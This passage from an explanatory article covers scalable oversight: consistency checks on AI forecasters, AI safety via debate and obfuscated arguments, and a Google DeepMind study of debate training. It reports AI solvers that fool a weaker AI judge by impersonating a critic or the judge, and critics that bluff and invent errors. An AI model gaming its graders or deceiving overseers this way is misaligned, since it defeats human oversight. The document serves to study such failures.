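2. Pay $50 for a ticket that pays $100 if it rains and the match is cancelled, with a refund if it stays dry.
3. Sell the forecaster, for $40, a ticket that pays $100 if it rains and the match is cancelled.

| | Dry | Rain, match goes ahead | Rain, match cancelled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bet 1 | −$30 | +$20 | +$20 |
| Bet 2 | $0 | −$50 | +$50 |
| Bet 3 | +$40 | +$40 | −$60 |
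| Total | +$10 | +$10 | +$10 |

The bettor makes $10 whatever happens, without knowing anything about the weather. The profit per $1 ticket is the gap between the stated probability of both events and the product of the other two probabilities, here 0.40 − 0.30. If the stated probability of both events is too low, the bettor reverses all three bets.

A Dutch book is a set of bets that profits in every outcome. The mathematician Bruno de Finetti proved that one exists exactly when a forecaster's stated probabilities do not fit any single probability distribution. The guaranteed profit therefore measures how inconsistent those probabilities are, and an overseer can calculate it before anyone knows what will happen.

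### Language models as forecasters

Fluri and colleagues asked GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4 to forecast events that were years away. The table shows how often the forecasts broke each rule badly, meaning by more than 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1. For an event and its opposite, that means their probabilities add up to less than 80% or more than 120%.

| Rule | GPT-3.5-turbo | GPT-4 | GPT-4, told to consider the opposite question |
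|---|---|---|---|
| An event and its opposite add up to 100% | 52.6% | 10.9% | 2.9% |
| Rewording the question changes nothing | 30.8% | 12.5% | 17.3% |
| Records and running totals never go backwards | 42.0% | 16.0% | Not tested |
| Conditional probabilities agree (Bayes' rule) | 68.6% | 58.8% | 68.6% |

GPT-4 did better than its predecessor on every rule, but only slightly on the hardest one. The last column shows GPT-4's results when the researchers told it to work out the opposite question and answer both together. This instruction nearly removed the contradictions it targeted but did not help with the others.

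*Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024) extended this work to ten rules and compared the results with what later happened. It counted a rule as broken when the contradiction was at least as serious as giving an event and its opposite probabilities that add up to 110%. OpenAI's o1-mini, an early reasoning model, broke the rule from the rain example on 41% of question sets drawn from forecasting websites and 66% of those from news articles.

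Forecasters that broke this rule less tended to be more accurate, with correlations of 0.92 and 0.71 on the two sets of questions. Other rules were much less informative. For example, the correlation for the rule about an event and its opposite was 0.60 on one set and −0.36 on the other. Some of the correlation probably exists only because better models are better at both following the rules and forecasting accurately.

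Paleka and colleagues also tried to produce better forecasts by removing the contradictions. Their program asked a model several related questions and adjusted the answers until they agreed. The adjusted forecasts broke the targeted rule less often, but they were not reliably more accurate or more consistent with other rules.

All of these models are now far behind the best ones, so their error rates are out of date. In the newest study, *Dutch Books for Language Models* (September 2026), Andrews and Sarkar tested 15 models, including Claude Fable 5 and three versions of GPT-5.6. For each of 100 combinations of a share and a date, they asked 14 related questions about the next day's return, each in a separate session. They then calculated the largest profit a bettor could guarantee.

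That profit ranged from about 0.2 cents per dollar staked for the open model GPT-OSS-120B to about 20 cents for Mistral Small 3.2. The models differed much less in accuracy, although the more coherent ones again tended to be more accurate. 95% of GPT-OSS-120B's answers were identical in all five repetitions, so its contradictions were not just random noise.

Andrews and Sarkar tested small changes to the question on only one model, GPT-OSS-120B, and found large effects. The model contradicted itself more when the person asking mentioned having had coffee that morning. When it received all 14 questions at once, the contradictions almost disappeared, which suggests that it could make its answers agree when it saw the questions together. An overseer looking for contradictions should therefore ask the questions separately, and should worry about a system that can guess which other questions are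 coming.

### Where these methods stop working

A forecaster can be perfectly consistent and still be useless. One that answers 50% to every question satisfies several of the consistency rules that Paleka and colleagues tested. Andrews and Sarkar describe a forecaster that is certain every share price will rise by exactly 150%. Its probabilities all fit one distribution, so no Dutch book (a set of bets that guarantees it a loss) can be made against it. But a bettor who knew anything about shares would soon win money from it.

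A wrong goal can escape detection in the same way. Suppose an AI adviser has the goal of getting its clients to buy shares in one company. It could calculate every forecast on the assumption that the company will prosper. The forecasts would then agree with one another, and de Finetti's theorem guarantees that no further question testing their consistency would expose the goal. To detect it, the overseer would have to know something about the company.

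Consistency checks also become less useful if developers train on them. Paleka and colleagues warn that a model could learn to pass the checks without becoming more accurate. The same risk applies to other rewards for consistency, such as rewarding a model for giving the same verdict when the order of two answers is swapped.

The search that beat KataGo doesn't need the program to contradict itself, but it relied on a huge number of games against a copy that never changed, each ending with a score that nobody could dispute. People cannot run a million trials of a five-year research programme or a national economic policy, and they may not agree afterwards on whether one had failed. KataGo also could not recognise a test and behave differently, as a superintelligent system might. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that Go programs may be unusually vulnerable.

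The automatic search in chess partly avoids the need for a clear loss because it uses the size of a contradiction as its score. A similar search might expose contradictions in a superintelligent system if overseers could question copies of it easily and often.

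## Debate between AI systems, and arguments whose flaw neither side can find

The search that beat KataGo worked because a machine looked for the flaw and the final score showed who was right. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed a similar contest for questions that have no score. Two AI systems argue against each other in front of a person, who picks the winner. Each system gains by exposing the other's mistakes, so the person doesn't have to find them alone.

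### How a debate works

The debaters can be two copies of the same model. A debate has four steps:

1. Both debaters see the question, and each states an answer.
2. They take turns making short statements, up to a limit.
3. The judge reads the exchange and decides which debater said the most true and useful things.
4. The winner gains what the loser loses.

In training, the model debates many times and adjusts to win more often. Afterwards, it can answer questions without a debate. Nobody assigns a debater to lie, and both debaters may give the same answer.

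Suppose two debaters, Alice and Bob, are asked where to go on holiday. Alice answers first and says Alaska, and Bob says Bali. Bali sounds warmer, so the judge leans towards Bob. Alice points out that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time. Bob replies that an express service takes only two weeks. If Alice cannot answer that, Bob wins. The judge only has to settle the last disputed point, without comparing every destination or hearing every argument about Bali.

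A debate can be short because it follows a single line of argument. The full case for an answer is a tree of claims, objections to those claims, replies to those objections, and so on. The debaters together choose one path through this tree. If both always make their best move, the outcome of that path is evidence about the whole tree. Similarly, a beginner can learn something about which of two Go professionals is stronger by watching them play one game.

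Debate depends on the central claim of Irving and colleagues' paper, that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". A liar has to defend every statement, whereas the opponent has to refute only one. Irving and colleagues treat this claim as something to test. It could fail, for example, if judges reject good arguments for conclusions they dislike.

"AI Safety via Debate" reported a first test using images of handwritten digits. Two programs saw the whole image and argued for different digits, one of which was always correct. The judge, another program, saw only six pixels. When the pixels were random, the judge identified 59.4% of the digits. When the debaters took turns choosing them, the honest debater won 88.9% of the time. But the debaters could only reveal real pixels, whereas in a debate in words they could misstate the evidence.

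### What a weak judge can settle

Irving and colleagues also compared debate with the classes that computer scientists use to sort problems by difficulty. They assumed that the judge is a fast algorithm that never makes a mistake and that the debaters have unlimited computing power.

| Help for the judge | What the judge can settle | Class | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Problems the judge can solve quickly | P | Is this number prime? |
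| One system that offers a solution | Problems whose solutions the judge can check quickly | NP | Can this large sudoku grid be completed? |
| Two systems that debate for many rounds | Problems a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, however long it takes | PSPACE | Who wins a turn-limited game of Go if both sides play perfectly? |

One of their examples is counting prime numbers. There are 25 primes up to 100. Suppose Alice claims there are 26:

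1. Alice has to say how many are in each half, and answers 15 up to 50 and 11 from 51 to 100.
2. Bob knows that the second half contains only 10, so Bob challenges that half.
3. Alice splits the second half in two and gives a count for each part. Bob again challenges the wrong one.
4. After at most seven splits, a single number is left, such as 99, which Alice has to call prime. The judge sees that 99 is 9 × 11, and Bob wins.

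The judge does some addition and checks one number. For a range of a trillion numbers, about 40 splits would be enough.

At every split, however, Bob has to identify which half contains the mistake. A debater with unlimited computing power can always do this, but a real system might detect that the total is wrong without being able to count either half. If Bob had to guess each time, his chance of being right would be 1 in 128 for seven splits in a row and about one in a trillion for 40.

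### Human debaters and physics questions

In the second half of 2019, Elizabeth Barnes and others at OpenAI tested debate on people. *Writeup*, a 2020 post by Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, describes the work. Debaters who understood physics stood in for advanced AI systems, and judges who found the questions confusing stood in for human overseers. One question was whether the water level changes when a floating ice cube with a large air bubble in it melts. One debater honestly defended the right answer, while the other defended a wrong answer by any means that might work. The team wanted judges to pick the right answer more than 90% of the time after spending at most ten minutes on a debate.

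The first debates did not work reliably, even with smart, motivated judges who spent about an hour on them. The team therefore stopped collecting statistics and tried to find and close loopholes one by one. The table lists some of these loopholes, including several from a second post, Barnes and Christiano's *Debate update* (December 2020).

| Dishonest tactic | New rule |
|---|---|
| Dodging questions and changing the subject | Each debater lists short claims, the opponent lists objections, and the debate continues on one disputed point |
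| Making true statements that together suggest something false | A debater may dispute whether the statements support the answer |
| Switching between two meanings of a phrase | A debater may question an earlier copy of the opponent |
| Returning to the same point forever | A debater has to pay points to choose where the debate goes next |
| Claiming to be 99.99% sure when 98% would be right | The score depends on how accurate the stated probabilities are, not on who wins |

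The third tactic came up in a debate about an iceberg with air inside it. The dishonest debater argued that when the air escapes, the iceberg's displacement (the volume of water it pushes aside) increases, so water spills over the edge of the tub. The displacement of the ice alone does increase, but water would spill only if the combined displacement of the ice and air increased, which it does not. The dishonest debater used whichever meaning of "the iceberg" suited the latest objection, and the honest debater could not reliably explain this to the judge within the character limit.

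To stop this, the team introduced cross-examination. The opponent may question a copy of the debater saved just after the ambiguous statement, so the copy doesn't know which part of the argument the opponent later attacked. If the copy chooses one meaning, the opponent can attack the step that fails under that meaning. If different copies choose different meanings, the opponent can show the judge the contradiction. Nobody can copy a person, so the human debaters approximated this by going back and replaying part of the debate, or by bringing in a teammate who had seen only the earlier part. Copying an AI system would be easy, and cross-examining the copies would let a judge who knows no physics see that an argument is inconsistent.

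### The flaw that neither debater could find

Barnes ran into the remaining problem while arguing both sides of a debate about whether water squirts equally far from two pipes. Barnes reasoned that without friction the distances had to be equal, because otherwise someone could build a perpetual motion machine. But another argument, based on Bernoulli's principle that a fluid's pressure is lower where it flows faster, seemed to show that one pipe would squirt farther. Barnes was fairly sure that this argument was wrong but, as the honest debater, could not identify the flaw. Under the rules at the time, an argument counted as correct if the opponent could not show a flaw in it.

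Barnes and Christiano call a false argument obfuscated when it has so many parts that neither debater can find the flaw. As far as they could tell, a debater could construct one for every physics question they were studying. The dishonest debater picks a smaller claim that would probably be true if the wrong answer were right, and that has about an even chance of being true otherwise. The debater asserts this claim, argues that it supports the wrong answer, and then defends both the claim and that argument in the same way. This produces many plausible claims, and even the debater who made them does not know which are false.

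Their version in formal logic shows why this works. Suppose F is false and a debater wants to argue for it. The debater picks any statement A that is about as likely to be true as false, and makes two claims:

1. A is true.
2. If A is true, then F is true.

Exactly one of these two claims is false. If A is true, the second claim is false because it leads from a truth to a falsehood. If A is false, the first claim is false, and the second counts as true by the rules of logic. The debater can split each claim again in a similar way. After seven rounds there are 128 claims, and exactly one is false.

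Barnes and Christiano also give an example from cryptography. RSA-2048 is a published number with 617 digits. Fast tests show that it isn't prime, but nobody has published its factors. A dishonest debater could pick a number X and claim that RSA-2048 has no prime factor below X and none above X. Both debaters know that at least one claim is wrong, but an opponent who could reliably identify a wrong one could also factor the number. Barnes and Christiano do not expect this trick to fool a judge, who could learn that testing for primes is much easier than finding factors. They found no comparable warning sign in the physics arguments.

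The honest debater can tell the judge that an argument must contain a flaw, but a dishonest debater can say the same about a long argument that is correct. Some of the honest arguments, like the obfuscated ones, were long and depended on many claims at once. The honest debaters also had to present arguments that differed from their own reasons for believing the answer, because experts often rely on experience and intuition that they cannot pass on to a judge.

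An AI system with a fault it does not know about could be in the same position as Barnes, whose beliefs about physics supported two incompatible answers. Barnes noticed the conflict, but if only the argument from Bernoulli's principle had come to mind, neither side would have had a reason to object. A debate between two copies of one model can reveal only what at least one of them can notice, and they are likely to have the same blind spots because they have the same training.

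### One wrong step in a hundred

Suppose an AI system incorrectly claims that a new reactor design is safe and supports the claim with a 100-step argument. Every step is plausible and the conclusion depends on all of them, but one is wrong. Each step is so technical that settling it would take a long debate of its own. The other debater is sure that the design is unsafe but does not know which step is wrong, and may challenge only one.

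Suppose a debater argues in 100 steps that a design is safe, and one step is wrong, but neither side can find it. An opponent who challenges a step at random has a 1% chance of picking the wrong one. In the other 99% of debates, the first debater defends a true step and wins. Now suppose the design is safe and all 100 steps are true. A dishonest opponent can still claim that one of them must be wrong and challenge one at random. The first debater defends that step and wins, so the judge sees almost the same thing in both cases.

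Repeating the debate only slowly improves the honest side's chance of finding the flaw. The honest side would need 459 random challenges to have a 99% chance of picking the wrong step at least once. If the wrong step itself rests on 100 smaller steps, one of which is wrong, the honest side would need about 100 times as many.

A judge can be confident in each step of an argument without having good reason to be confident in the whole. If a judge is 99% sure of each of 100 independent steps, the probability that all are right is only 0.99^100, or about 37%. Barnes and Christiano encountered this problem in their honest arguments, where judges often had to be at least 99% confident about a single point to favour the honest side. They thought this was probably more confidence than judges could be expected to have.

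They conclude that people can trust such an argument only if random checks would be likely to expose it when it is false. Random checks would be likely to do so if the argument is short, or if it would take many flaws to overturn the conclusion. They believe that many important decisions cannot be justified by either kind of argument.

### Writing out the whole argument

In the reactor example, the honest debater had to guess because the steps were only summaries of longer arguments. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) avoids this by requiring one debater to write out the whole argument in steps small enough for a person to judge. The second debater reads all of it and points to a mistake, and the person judges only that step. The second debater could then check the reactor calculations line by line.

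Brown-Cohen and colleagues call the method doubly efficient because it limits the work of both the debaters and the judge. In the simplest version, if a computer could solve the problem in T steps using S units of memory, the honest debater needs roughly T log T steps and the judge roughly S log T. The number of human judgments does not grow with the problem. The honest side can win even if the dishonest side has unlimited computing power. They also extended the result to human judgments that vary from one occasion to the next, and wrote that theorem in the proof language Lean.

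One example is an AI that drafts laws and contracts, where misplaced commas have cost companies and governments millions of dollars. A person could not read every long draft during training, but with this protocol they would rate only a small, fixed number of sentences per draft, however long it is.

The drawback is that somebody has to write the full argument. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, a 2024 post, warns that an argument in steps people can judge may be far too long for an AI to produce, even when the AI's own reasoning is short. According to the post, splitting the problem into parts and exploring only some of them makes obfuscated arguments possible again.

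*Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) counts how many bits of a debate and its input a judge has to read. In its protocol, Alice writes down the result of every step of a computation, and Bob names one faulty step. The judge reads Bob's message, Alice's result for that step and the two values that went into it. For a computation of s steps, the judge reads at most log₂ s + 3 bits, which is 33 bits for a billion steps.

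The paper gives the example of an input of a million bits, for which the judge needs "only around 20 queries". That is the base-2 logarithm of a million, and it is close to the minimum for any protocol when every bit of the input matters. The upper limit also depends on the length of the computation, and for a trillion steps it is 43 queries. But Brown-Cohen and colleagues assume that the debaters have unlimited computing power, so Bob always finds the faulty step. They leave open whether judges could read so little if the debaters had limited computing power. In Barnes's experiments, the difficulty was that the honest debater could not find the faulty step to show the judge.

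### Making the other side find the error

In 2025, researchers proposed a protocol aimed directly at obfuscated arguments. The current version is Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*. It gives the debaters different jobs:

1. The prover answers a yes-or-no question, and the estimator states the probability that the true answer is yes.
2. The prover splits the problem into smaller claims that together are meant to establish the answer.
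3. The estimator states how likely each smaller claim is to be true, and how those probabilities depend on one another.
4. The prover picks one of the smaller claims and says whether the estimator's probability for it is too high or too low.
5. The debate continues on that claim until it is simple enough for a person to judge.

The prover earns points by correctly predicting the direction of the estimator's error, and earns more when the error is larger. The protocol also compares the estimator's probabilities in each round with the probability it gave for the larger claim in the round before. An estimator that starts with a false probability and later switches to the truth therefore becomes inconsistent, and the prover can gain points from the inconsistency.

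In an ordinary debate, the honest side lost because it couldn't find the flaw. Here the estimator can say that exactly one of the 100 reactor steps is wrong and that it has no idea which, giving each step a 99% chance of being true. The prover then has to find an error in those probabilities. If the prover does not know where the flaw is either, it gains nothing on average:

| Step the prover picks | Chance | Points for "too low" | Points for "too high" |
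|---|---|---|---|
| A true step | 99% | +0.01 | −0.01 |
| The wrong step | 1% | −0.99 | +0.99 |
| Average | | 0 | 0 |

If the prover knew which step was wrong, the estimator could do better too. In the proof, the estimator can use the prover's abilities, so it can recognise anything the prover can.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest prover is guaranteed a minimum average score against any estimator if it can answer all the smaller claims correctly and its argument is stable in a sense explained below. They also prove that for any dishonest prover, there is an estimator that limits the prover's average score to an amount proportional to how often its answers are correct, plus a small margin. This estimator needs only moderately more computing power than the prover. Training that rewards these scores should therefore push the prover towards correct answers.

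### Arguments that depend on every step

An argument is stable if small doubts about its parts cause only small doubts about its conclusion. Suppose each part has a probability of at most ε of being wrong. The argument is ρ-stable if its conclusion then has a probability of at most ρ × ε of changing, however the doubts are combined, so a lower ρ means a more robust argument.

The paper's example is a drug that two-thirds of published studies support. A quarter of the favourable studies would have to be wrong to overturn that majority. If each favourable study has a 25% chance of being wrong, the worst case is that exactly a quarter of them are always wrong, which makes the majority certain to disappear. A 25% doubt about each study can thus become a 100% doubt about the conclusion, so ρ is 4.

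The reactor argument has a ρ of 100, because a 1% doubt about each step can make it certain that one of them is wrong. Even if the design is safe and all 100 steps are true, a dishonest estimator could exploit this by claiming that exactly one step is wrong and giving each a 99% chance of being true. The honest prover can challenge any step's probability as too low, but this earns only 0.01 points. If the debate's designers had set the scores for arguments with a ρ of 4 and a single round of splitting, the prover would have earned 1/4², or 0.0625 points, against an honest estimator, so the estimator would gain by lying.

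Designers could set the scores for a ρ of 100 instead, but the honest prover's guaranteed average would then fall to 1/100², or 0.0001, which is a very weak signal to train on. More rounds weaken it further, because the guaranteed average with d rounds of splitting is 1/ρ^(d+1).

The protocol rejects an unstable argument whether it is true or false. This is safe, but some correct answers lose even when both debaters know they are correct. Mathematical proofs are a difficulty because a single bad step can ruin them. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that future protocols might send mathematical claims to an automatic proof checker and use debate for evidence that comes from many uncertain sources. A safety case for a reactor could contain both kinds of argument, and engineers would have to build in enough redundancy that no single calculation decided the outcome.

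The computation the estimator needs also grows exponentially with the number of claims in each round, so the prover would have to split the 100 steps a few at a time. The guarantees hold on average over many questions, so the judge may still be wrong about any particular one. The proof shows that a good estimator exists, but its procedure for constructing one requires the correct answers, so nobody could run it on questions where people don't know them. Ordinary training would have to find a good estimator another way.

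The protocol offers some help with faults unknown to the system. If the prover cannot break a problem into stable claims that it can answer, its average score against a good estimator falls below a known threshold. Overseers can then tell that training has not succeeded, but not what the system is wrong about. They also have to know that the estimator is playing well, since a weak one could let the score rise again.

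The main theorem in the paper's first version was wrong because it defined stability with conditional probabilities, meaning the probability of one claim given others. Three other researchers, Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun, found the error, corrected it and became co-authors. They could find and fix it because the whole argument was written out and they understood the mathematics.

### What a safety case would need

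A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. In *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, Hilton, Buhl and colleagues (2025) say that debate would have to be combined with a solution to obfuscated arguments, good human input and what they call exploration guarantees. Together, these would solve outer alignment, which means that training rewards the behaviour people actually want.

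Exploration matters because the theorems describe the best strategies, which training may never find. If the model seldom tries a strong objection, it cannot learn that the objection wins, and false arguments will keep succeeding. Google DeepMind has since tested what models learn when they train by debating. Human input matters because every protocol in this section ends with a person's judgment, and debaters can learn to exploit that person's mistakes, as they can with any other grader.

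Outer alignment concerns only what training rewards, so a model could debate honestly throughout training and still have learned some other goal, as in a treacherous turn. A full safety case therefore also needs evidence about what the model has learned and how it will behave after training.

Irving co-wrote the original debate proposal and all the later protocols described here. In August 2026, a month after the corrected prover-estimator paper, he told 80,000 Hours that "we don't have a good solution to this problem" of obfuscated arguments. His remark is consistent with the paper, which claims only to mitigate the problem, and only for stable arguments.

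Irving also expects the problem to affect other methods that use AI systems to help supervise AI systems. These include amplification, in which a person answers a hard question by giving parts of it to copies of a model, and constitutional AI, in which a model judges answers against written principles. In either method, a model may be good at finding evidence for a claim but bad at finding evidence against it, so the claim is accepted by default. Irving thinks there is a good chance, though not a certainty, that developers will run into this as models pass the point where people can supervise them reliably.

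Experiments on today's models may not reveal the problem of arguments whose flaw neither side can find. According to Irving, models lose accuracy after only a couple of turns of adversarial argument, while people can debate for hours and exchange hundreds of points. A superintelligent system could presumably debate for much longer, and its arguments could have far more places where a flaw could go unnoticed.

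## Google DeepMind's experiment in training by debate with a weaker AI judge

In August 2026, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues at Google DeepMind published *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (reinforcement learning from AI feedback). They trained a language model on mathematics by having it debate against itself, to test whether an opponent would stop it from learning to fool a weaker AI judge. The debates were much shorter than those between Barnes's human debaters, with one solution, one critique and sometimes one reply.

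### The solver, the critic and the judge

The model in training belonged to the Gemini 2.5 Flash class. The judge was Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a smaller and less capable model that stayed the same throughout. The problems were similar to those in the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a competition for strong high-school students, and each had one correct final answer. The judge solved 66.7% of the test problems on its own. The model in training started slightly below that level and soon passed it.

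A debate had three steps, and the same model played both the solver and the critic:

1. The solver wrote a solution that ended in a final answer.
2. The critic read the problem and the solution, and wrote a critique.
3. The judge read everything and decided whether the final answer was correct.

The judge gave eight independent verdicts on each debate. The solver's reward was the share of verdicts that favored its solution, and the critic's reward was the remaining share. If six of the eight favored the solution, the solver earned 0.75 and the critic 0.25. Both could reason privately before writing, and the judge saw only their finished text. Critiques were limited to 50, 100 or 150 words, depending on the run, and the critic lost reward for exceeding the limit.

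For comparison, the team also trained the model without a critic, so the judge graded each solution unaided. In a third version, an automatic checker compared the final answer with the correct one. This perfect grading gave a rough upper limit on how well the other two versions could do.

The critic's only purpose is to make the grades more accurate. In a blog post with the same title as the paper, Brown-Cohen and Kenton explain that developers would keep only the solver's first answer after training. Brown-Cohen and Kenton compare the critic to a lawyer who argues a case as strongly as possible whatever the truth. They would accept some lying from the critic, as long as the solver ended up giving correct answers.

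### Measuring reward hacking

Because the reward also rises when the judge accepts more wrong solutions, Kenton and colleagues compared the judge's verdicts with the correct answers, which they kept out of the training in both versions that used the judge. Their measure was the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), which is 1 when every verdict is right and 0 when the verdicts have no relation to the truth:

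MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN))

TP and FP are the numbers of correct and wrong solutions that the judge accepts. TN and FN are the numbers of wrong and correct solutions that it rejects. Suppose a model writes 100 solutions early in training and 100 more later, and 70 are correct each time:

| | Early | Late |
|---|---|---|
| Correct solutions accepted | 65 of 70 | 68 of 70 |
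| Wrong solutions accepted | 5 of 30 | 24 of 30 |
| Average reward | 0.70 | 0.92 |
| MCC | 0.76 | 0.29 |

This model has not improved, but its reward has risen by almost a third because the judge now accepts most of its wrong answers. Kenton and colleagues count a falling MCC as reward hacking.

### Results with and without a critic

Without a critic, the reward kept rising while the MCC fell steadily. Accuracy improved at first, peaked and then declined. With a critic, the MCC stayed stable for much longer, and accuracy stayed near its peak. These were the highest accuracies on problems the model had not trained on:

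| Grading during training | Peak accuracy |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% |
| Judge with a critic | 74.7% |
| Perfect grading | 77.3% |

The paper reports that debate recovered 45% of the performance gap, or (74.74 − 72.63) / (77.30 − 72.63) with unrounded figures. This gap is measured from the score of the model trained with the judge alone. Weak-to-strong studies usually measure the gap from the weak supervisor's own score, so the 45% is not directly comparable with their figures. Measured from the judge's own score of 66.7%, training with the judge alone recovers 56% of the gap, and adding a critic raises this to 76%.

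The difference in peak accuracy is only about two percentage points, and it comes from three runs without a critic and four with one. Kenton and colleagues estimate a 99.87% probability that debate has the higher peak, but acknowledge that this is overconfident because it treats repeated attempts at the same problem as independent. The perfect-grading figure comes from a single run.

The researchers consider the stability more important than the higher peak in accuracy, and they are probably right. They could find the peak only because they knew the correct answers. A developer without those answers would see only the rising reward and could easily keep training long after accuracy had started to fall.

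Some of the stability might come from slower learning. To keep the debates stable, the team cut the learning rate to a quarter, and only about half of the training examples taught the solver to write solutions. A solver that learns more slowly would take longer to learn to fool the judge. But slower learning can't easily explain why the solutions looked different late in training.

### How the solver fooled the judge

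In one problem, a boss puts nine letters on a secretary's pile, one at a time, during the day. The secretary always types the letter on top, and has typed letter 8 by lunchtime. The question is how many typing orders are possible after lunch. A solver trained without a critic assumed that letter 9 would always come first after lunch, and answered 128. The correct answer is 704, because letter 9 might arrive later in the afternoon, or the secretary might have typed it before lunch.

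The solver then added a review of its own work by an imaginary critic, whom the paper calls Bob. The review included the line "Bob can't find flaws", and the solver then called the problem an "easy win". The judge accepted the answer.

This was typical. When training without a critic was 30% complete, solvers impersonated the judge or the critic in about 90% of their solutions, and by 60% they did so in nearly all of them. They also used authoritative language and declared some problems flawed. The judge's written evaluations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

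Hacking began even sooner when the team trained on only a fifth of the problems. Kenton and colleagues suggest that a judge has much the same weaknesses on every question, while the mathematics differs from problem to problem. A trick that works on the judge once is therefore likely to work on problems the model has never seen.

Irving described a similar effect in the board game Go when he spoke to 80,000 Hours. A program trained only to beat a fixed opponent of limited strength learns moves that work against that opponent but loses badly to a strong one. Irving, a fairly strong amateur, noticed the same thing in his own play after too many games against weak players. The program that beat KataGo but loses to human amateurs is an extreme case. Brown-Cohen and Kenton suspect that strong enough training will find flaws in any fixed grader, however intelligent, unless something in the training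 prevents it. If so, replacing the judge with a group of human experts would only delay the problem.

With a critic, the impersonations did not appear late in training, although the solver still took shortcuts and sometimes called a problem flawed. In one debate, the solver had to find the smallest possible value of an expression but evaluated it at a point the variables cannot reach. The critic, limited to 100 words, explained why the point was impossible. The judge then tried and failed to solve the problem, but it confirmed the error and rejected the solution, which is how debate is meant to help a weak judge. In another debate, the critic invented an objection to a correct solution, and the judge worked through the algebra and dismissed it.

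### A weaker judge and a solver with orders to cheat

The team then weakened the judge by turning off its private reasoning and limiting its evaluations to fewer than 50 words, which made it unlikely to solve many problems by itself. Without a critic, the solver learned to fool this judge very quickly. A critic slowed the decline in the judge's MCC, and letting the solver reply to the critic slowed it further. With both the critique and the reply, the solver became almost as accurate as it had with the normal judge and a critique. The reply had made no difference with the normal judge.

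The debates were less encouraging than the scores. The critic often bluffed, for example by making up quotations from the solution or falsely claiming that the solver had misread the problem. The solver replied with bold type, capital letters and accusations. The solver's first answers improved, but Kenton and colleagues admit that the later turns were not what they had hoped for.

In another test, the researchers instructed the solver to give wrong answers that looked convincing. Early in training it followed the instruction, and sometimes revealed this with remarks such as "Wait, I was supposed to give a wrong answer". Later it ignored the instruction and solved the problems properly. Its accuracy peaked at about the same level as without the instruction.

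This is less reassuring than it sounds, because the solver also recovered when it trained without a critic. Much of the recovery therefore came from the reward rather than the debate. A model can also easily learn to ignore an instruction when doing so earns more reward. Kenton and colleagues call this a relatively mild test and leave models that have learned to misbehave for future work.

In a further test with the weakened judge, the researchers told the critic to mislead it. The solver still became about as accurate as in an ordinary debate, but the judge's verdicts were worse. The critic invented arithmetic errors throughout, and the judge continued to believe they were real.

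### When the critic fools the judge

The critic also learns to win, and it has the advantage of reading the solution before it writes. In early experiments without a word limit, its critiques became much longer and it won almost every debate, because the judge was biased towards long arguments. According to Brown-Cohen and Kenton, the solver's accuracy collapsed in those runs. The paper concludes that "hacking the judge is probably the default result" unless developers restrict the players.

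The critic's standard instructions were to be honest and to confirm correct solutions. It often did so early in training, but by the end it rarely accepted that a solution was correct. A second set of instructions, to make only the strongest case against the solution, produced the same behaviour. In some late critiques, the critic identified steps that the solver had skipped. In others, it objected to trivial ambiguities, such as whether a problem meant real or complex numbers.

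A word limit stopped the critic from taking over, but it may also stop the critic from explaining a subtle error. In the reactor example, 100 words would be enough to point to a wrong step, but probably not to show a non-expert why it is wrong. A superintelligent critic might also need only a few words to mislead a judge, so a limit that works on current models may not keep working.

The judge may be a bigger obstacle than the critic. In a separate experiment, Kenton and colleagues trained only the critic, using the correct answers. It learned fairly well to tell correct solutions from wrong ones. But it improved only slowly when its reward depended on convincing the judge of the right verdict. They think the judge might have been too inconsistent for the critic to learn from, or too reluctant to change its verdict.

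Two simpler remedies without a critic did worse than ordinary grading. One showed the judge two solutions and asked which was better, and the model learned to exploit this even faster. The other made the solver write short numbered steps, but accuracy peaked lower and then fell quickly.

### Other experiments with AI debaters

In most earlier experiments, the debaters had information that the judge lacked. *Empirical Progress on Debate* describes the usual set-up, in which the debaters can quote from a story of 5,000 to 8,000 words that the judge has not read. Khan et al. (2024) found that debate helped judges in this situation. Kenton et al. (2024) found weaker and more mixed benefits when the judge could see everything the debaters saw. Debate may therefore have helped partly by showing judges the right passages, which is easier than helping them check difficult reasoning.

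In *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024), Arnesen, Rein and Michael did train their debaters, again on questions about stories. But they assigned each side an answer, so debaters often had to defend a wrong one. In the Google DeepMind experiment, the solver chose its own answer, as it would in normal use.

Wells and colleagues ran a similar experiment in 2026 in which the critic exploited the judge more and more. According to Kenton and colleagues, the problems were easier, and the solver could already do most of them when training began. The solver's accuracy still rose, even though the critic was winning with baseless criticism. A solver can learn from a judge that rejects many correct solutions if the judge rejects wrong ones more often. In the longer debates, the critic learned to agree with the solution at first and then condemn it in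 the last turn, when the solver could no longer answer.

Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, studied when a critic helps, without training any models. They compared debate with consultancy, in which one AI argues for its answer unopposed. Their score gives equal weight to recognising correct answers and recognising wrong ones, so a judge can't do well by accepting everything. The table shows how much the score changed when they added a critic, and in what share of its correct verdicts the judge had done its own checking.

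| Debater and judge | Task | Change in score | Checking in consultancy | Checking in debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.5 | Visual puzzles | +15.7 points | 100% | 100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash | Visual puzzles | +14.0 | 88% | 91% |
| Qwen3.5-122B and Qwen3.5-35B | Programming | +14.0 | 99% | 98% |
| gpt-oss-120B and gpt-oss-20B | Programming | +1.4 | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B | Programming | −0.2 | 67% | 53% |

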